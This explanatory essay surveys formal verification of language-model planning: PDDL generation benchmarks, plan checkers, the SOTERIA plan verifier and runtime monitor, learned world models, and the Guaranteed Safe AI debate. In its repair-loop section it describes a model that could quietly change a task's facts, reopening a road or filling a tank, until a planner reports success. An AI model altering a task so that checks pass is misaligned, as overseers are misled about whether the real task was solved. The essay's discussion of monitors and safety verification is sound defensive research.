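Suppose a language model writes the `drive` action for the truck and the car but leaves out one effect, `(not (fuel ?v ?f))`. The file still parses, but after one drive the truck's tank counts as both half full and empty, so the truck can use the same half tank again.

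A planner still finds the original three-step plan, in which the truck drives to Paris and the car drives to Rome through Berlin. A plan validator accepts the plan, and it would work with real vehicles. But a search for dead ends now gives the wrong answer. It misses that the truck can get stranded in Berlin, because in this model the truck can drive on to Paris. It also reports that the car could get stuck in Madrid, which the real car doesn't have enough fuel to reach.

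A parser can detect an undeclared object, and a planner can detect an unreachable goal. Both check only the file, so a consistent file that describes the vehicles incorrectly passes both tests.

### How often do language models get it right?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a fairly easy version of the task in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. The language model receives the actions and writes only the problem file, which lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. A program generates the English descriptions directly from correct files, so the descriptions leave nothing vague. The test has 1,000 problems from 13 planning domains.

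Of the files the small model Llama 3.1-8B generated, 76.3% parsed, and a planner could solve 9.7% of those. After the model was trained on examples, 85.7% parsed, and the planner could solve 80.1% of those. The average overlap between the facts in the generated and correct files rose from 52.9% to 82.5%.

None of these figures measures how many files were exactly right. Jiang and colleagues also compare the resulting plans with reference plans and report up to 81.2% agreement. This figure is hard to interpret because, by their definitions, it should not exceed the share of all files that the planner could solve, which was about 69%.

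*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct. The review covers work since 2022, so these figures may come from models that are now obsolete.

*SPAR* (2025) tests whole domains that language models wrote for drones, including the actions. It runs plans from each generated domain in a trusted reference domain, then runs reference plans in the generated one. The reference plans succeeded more often than the plans from the generated domains, which suggests that the generated domains tend to allow plans they should reject.

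A domain that allows too much is less of a problem for a safety proof than for planning, but a few successful reference plans don't show that the domain allows everything the drone can do. All of those plans could work in a generated domain that leaves out the gust of wind that causes a crash.

### Repairing a file until the planner succeeds

Jiang and colleagues also put a planner in a loop with the language model. If the file doesn't parse or the planner finds no plan, the language model receives the error messages and makes a small correction, up to five times. In one example, the file lacks a connection between two places, so a truck can't move. The language model adds the connection after receiving the planner's feedback.

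The loop stops as soon as the planner finds a plan. This works in the benchmark because every test problem has a plan, so failing to find one always indicates a mistake. In practice, a problem may have no plan. If the road from Rome to Paris is closed, the truck can't get to Paris on half a tank, and a correct file has no solution. The loop would treat that file as faulty and have the language model revise it until the truck could get there. The instructions tell the model to preserve the meaning of the task, but the loop doesn't check this, so it would accept a file in which the model had reopened the road or filled the tank.

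For the trained Llama model, the loop only slightly raised the share of parsed files that the planner could solve, from 80.1% to 80.7%.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) uses a language model to compare the file with the English text and list contradictions and omissions. This judge could notice that the road is closed in the text. But its instructions are to prefer a reading that keeps the problem executable unless the text clearly rules that reading out, so it may still accept a convenient interpretation of an ambiguous text. The judge can also make mistakes, and it can't detect errors in the text itself.

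### Checking a language model's plans

A language model can also propose the plan itself, and a formal tool can then check it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans written in English into models for NuSMV, with the goal as an LTL formula. NuSMV then checked whether each plan was valid.

About 6.9% of the outputs gave no usable verdict, and 95.9% of the rest were correct. GPT-5 did better when it judged the plans directly, without NuSMV. It was right 99.6% of the time and took about a third as long. Ramani and colleagues also found models that passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. This can happen because NuSMV checks GPT-5's description of the plan, which may differ from the plan itself.

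*SafeInferCom* avoids this translation because it starts with correct PDDL files. Its verifier also checks draft plans while the language model is still reasoning. In one domain, a model with 32 billion parameters failed 32 of 100 tasks, and in 27 of those it had found a valid plan and then abandoned it. Stopping at the first valid plan and reporting errors along the way raised the model's success rate on 500 tasks from 82.8% to 93.2%. Allowing up to three full attempts raised it to 98.4%. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 500, so a language model isn't the best planner where good PDDL files already exist.

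Language model agents also use software tools, for example to cancel a flight booking. Blocking their unsafe actions one at a time may leave them unable to finish their tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, address this by checking a complete plan before the agent starts. A plan is a diagram of states and tool calls, with guards that choose between branches. The verifier Dafny checks three properties:

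- **Tool contracts:** every call meets the tool's stated preconditions.
- **Progress:** the plan can't get stuck.
- **Policy:** every path through the plan obeys the organisation's rules.

The progress check is a deadlock check for plans. Let Σ(s) describe every combination of values that the plan's variables can have in state s, and let g₁, …, gₙ be the guards on the ways out. Dafny has to prove that

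Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

so that at least one way out is always open. It also checks that Σ(s) can be true at all, which exposes branches that no run can enter.

In one example, an airline's policy forbids cancelling a booking if the passenger has already taken one of the booked flights. The language model's plan checks the age of the booking but not whether the passenger has taken any of the flights. Dafny rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool, and the language model has to correct it.

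A second component, a monitor, checks each call as the agent makes it. With the monitor, He and colleagues recorded no violations on 207 tasks with four language models. Plan checking alone reduced violations on the airline tasks only from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some plans never passed the check, and an agent can depart from a plan that passed.

The monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, so the absence of violations follows from the design. The more informative result is that the agents could still do their work. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. But on a set of long office and file-management tasks, no model completed more than 18.6%.

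These results depend on the rules being right. A language model drafted them and people corrected them, which took a few hours for each benchmark. He and colleagues also fixed some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. An organisation that uses the system would have to find such mistakes itself.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves that its system starts an irreversible action only when the action's preconditions hold, whatever planner is used, including a language model that hallucinates. The system records each fact as true, false or unknown, and only physical measurements can update this record. An irreversible action can start only if the record confirms all its preconditions. The proof assumes that the record is correct at the start and that every update is correct.

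The proof assumes that an action changes only the facts in its list of effects, so an unlisted effect, such as the loosened latch, would make the record wrong. The theorem also takes the preconditions as given, so it doesn't rule out a missing one.

These systems verify different things:

| System | What it checks | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ramani and colleagues | a translation of the plan | that the translation is faithful |
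| *SafeInferCom* | the plan | the PDDL files |
| *SOTERIA* | the plan and each tool call | the tool contracts and the encoded rules |
| *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* | each irreversible action before it starts | the sensors and the lists of preconditions and effects |

None of them verifies the world model or the policy, which is the language model's way of choosing actions in every situation it might face. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) address the policy more directly by training a language model on plans that a validator has approved and rewarding it for further valid plans. This makes safe plans more likely, but doesn't prove that the next plan will be safe. They rely on a separate checking system for a guarantee.

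### Rules learned from recorded runs

A learning algorithm can be designed so that its rules err on the strict side or the permissive side. A strict algorithm that learns from operators controlling the rover keeps as a precondition every fact that was true each time an action succeeded, and as an effect every fact that changed. If the rover has only picked up rocks in daylight, daylight becomes a precondition for picking up rocks.

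Plans built on such rules work if the recordings are complete and correct, each action always has the same effects, and its real preconditions are among the recorded facts. A real precondition held every time the action succeeded, so the algorithm keeps it. The rules therefore never allow a pick-up that would fail, though they may forbid some that would work.

More data makes the rules less strict. Suppose the algorithm could wrongly keep up to k facts as preconditions, and it sees n independent examples of an action succeeding. A superfluous fact that is false in more than a share ε/k of such cases survives all n examples with probability at most

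(1 − ε/k)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nε/k).

The probability that any such fact survives is therefore at most k·e^(−nε/k). If none survives, the rules wrongly forbid the action in at most a fraction ε of the cases where it would work. With 20 such facts, about 3,000 examples give 99% confidence that this fraction is at most 5%.

A safety check on strict rules covers every plan made from them if the rover does only what the plan says and nothing else changes its surroundings. It doesn't cover a pick-up that an operator orders at night, because the model doesn't allow that step. To cover such orders, an algorithm could learn permissive rules, which forbid an action only where recorded failures prove that it can't work. With few recorded failures, such a model allows almost everything, so the checker would report many false alarms. An engineer could sensibly have the algorithm learn both sets of rules, then plan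 with the strict set and check safety with the permissive one.

Real recordings are often incomplete. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) covers recordings that contain very little about the actions and states. If the arm jams when it is cold but no recording mentions the temperature, even the strictest algorithm can't learn that rule.

*PSALM-V* (2025) instead uses a language model to propose each action's preconditions and effects, then revises them based on what happens when a plan runs. This may need far fewer examples because the language model's training already covers a lot about ordinary objects. But the method can leave out a real precondition that happened to hold in every run, so the argument for strict rules doesn't apply.

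*SkillWrapper* (2025) has a robot invent its own facts to describe what its skills require and achieve. It proves that if the learned model is correct, the model correctly predicts what happens when the robot carries out a plan made with it. As with the earlier argument for transferring a safety proof to the real rover, someone still has to show that the model is correct.

### Neural networks that predict the next state

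A neural network that predicts the rover's next state has no preconditions or effects to inspect. But it is still a mathematical function, so a program can use reachability analysis to compute which outputs are possible for a whole range of inputs.

Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, written r(x) = max(0, x). Consider a tiny network with two such units:

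y = r(x) − r(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

The true output is always between 0 and 1. A simple analysis treats each unit separately. Since r(x) is between 0 and 2 and r(x − 1) is between 0 and 1, it gives a range of −1 to 2 for y. This is a sound over-approximation, but it is three times as wide as the true range because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same x. If the analysis feeds this range back in to predict another step, the excess can grow until the range is too wide to be useful.

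An exact analysis treats each combination of on and off units as a separate case. Within each case the network is linear and easy to analyse, but n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Thirty such units can produce more than a billion cases, and a network that predicts camera images has far more than thirty units.

Even an exact result describes the network's predictions, which may differ from what the rover does. Suppose each prediction is wrong by at most e, and a difference between two inputs can grow by at most a factor L as it passes through the network. If d is the error so far, the error after the next step is at most Ld + e. Starting from zero, the error after H steps is at most

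e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

Suppose the network predicts how much of the battery's 60 units the rover has used, with e = 0.1. If L = 1, the error after 10 steps is at most 1 unit. If L = 1.5, it may reach 11.3 units, which is more than the 11 units the rover has to spare on its longest trip. The engineer also needs a value for e, which test runs can help estimate for familiar ground, but a planner may choose routes that nobody has tested.

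*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a research programme in which agents would learn a predictive network and a simpler symbolic model together, and use the symbolic one for verification. It cites research that has produced world models with a measurable error between the two. A measured error would still need a margin for situations the measurements did not cover.

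Another option is to train a second network as a certificate. It assigns a number to every state so that the starting states score at most 0, the unsafe states score above 0, and no step leads from a score of 0 or less to a score above 0. The states that score at most 0 then form a set that no run can leave, like the certificates for unsolvable planning problems. Training may find such a function when a person couldn't, and a separate program can check it. Because the check uses the predictor's steps, it has to allow for the predictor's errors.

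### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this kind of verification for powerful AI systems in general. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the rover, these three parts would be the planning model, the battery rule and UPPAAL.

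The verifier can treat an AI system, such as a language model, as a black box and check only its proposed actions. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a strict proof. But the world model has to include every effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, err on the side of allowing too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

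| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions implicit in the training data |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they trust |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

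A neural network that predicts the rover's next state is at level 1. A probabilistic model written by a language model could reach level 3 if experts checked all of it.

### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can formally verify a model of the real world, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

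Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be accurate without being exact, for example by specifying only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, only a range that includes the real ones.

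This approach works well for some physical systems. Suppose a rover works among people, moves at up to 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second. The model lets people walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. While the rover is stopping, it moves at most 0.5 metres and a person moves at most 1 metre. If it brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres, it will have stopped before they touch. The proof depends only on the speed limits, a reliable sensor and reliable brakes, so it doesn't need to predict how people will behave.

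This answer is much weaker for a chatbot that gives advice. If the model assumes that people might do anything with an answer, every answer can lead to harm, and the verifier must reject them all. To approve any answer, the verifier needs a model that rules out some human behaviour, which requires the detailed knowledge that critics say nobody has. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

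They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which means that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't directly follow, because the system's knowledge might be spread through a network that nobody can read. A model that predicts the results of one plan may also miss much of what could go wrong, and a system often needs less knowledge to break something than a verifier needs to prove that it can't break.

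Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true and an advantage, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are good enough for a guarantee. A method that only aims to make accidents rarer can use a much less complete model.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority and says they are still hard to build.

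The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says it cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI systems because general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

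In May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that under its revised plan the programme had moved £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof, and would start with cybersecurity. The programme originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

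Ammann cites the urgent need for better security as the reason for the change, and doesn't present it as a concession about world models. But a formal model can come closest to the real system in software, so the new focus avoids much of the critics' objection. For subjects such as climate and economics, Ammann suggests verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write formally verified software, but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. A verified firewall can keep an attacker out of a power station, but it doesn't determine whether an AI system authorized to control the station will run it safely.
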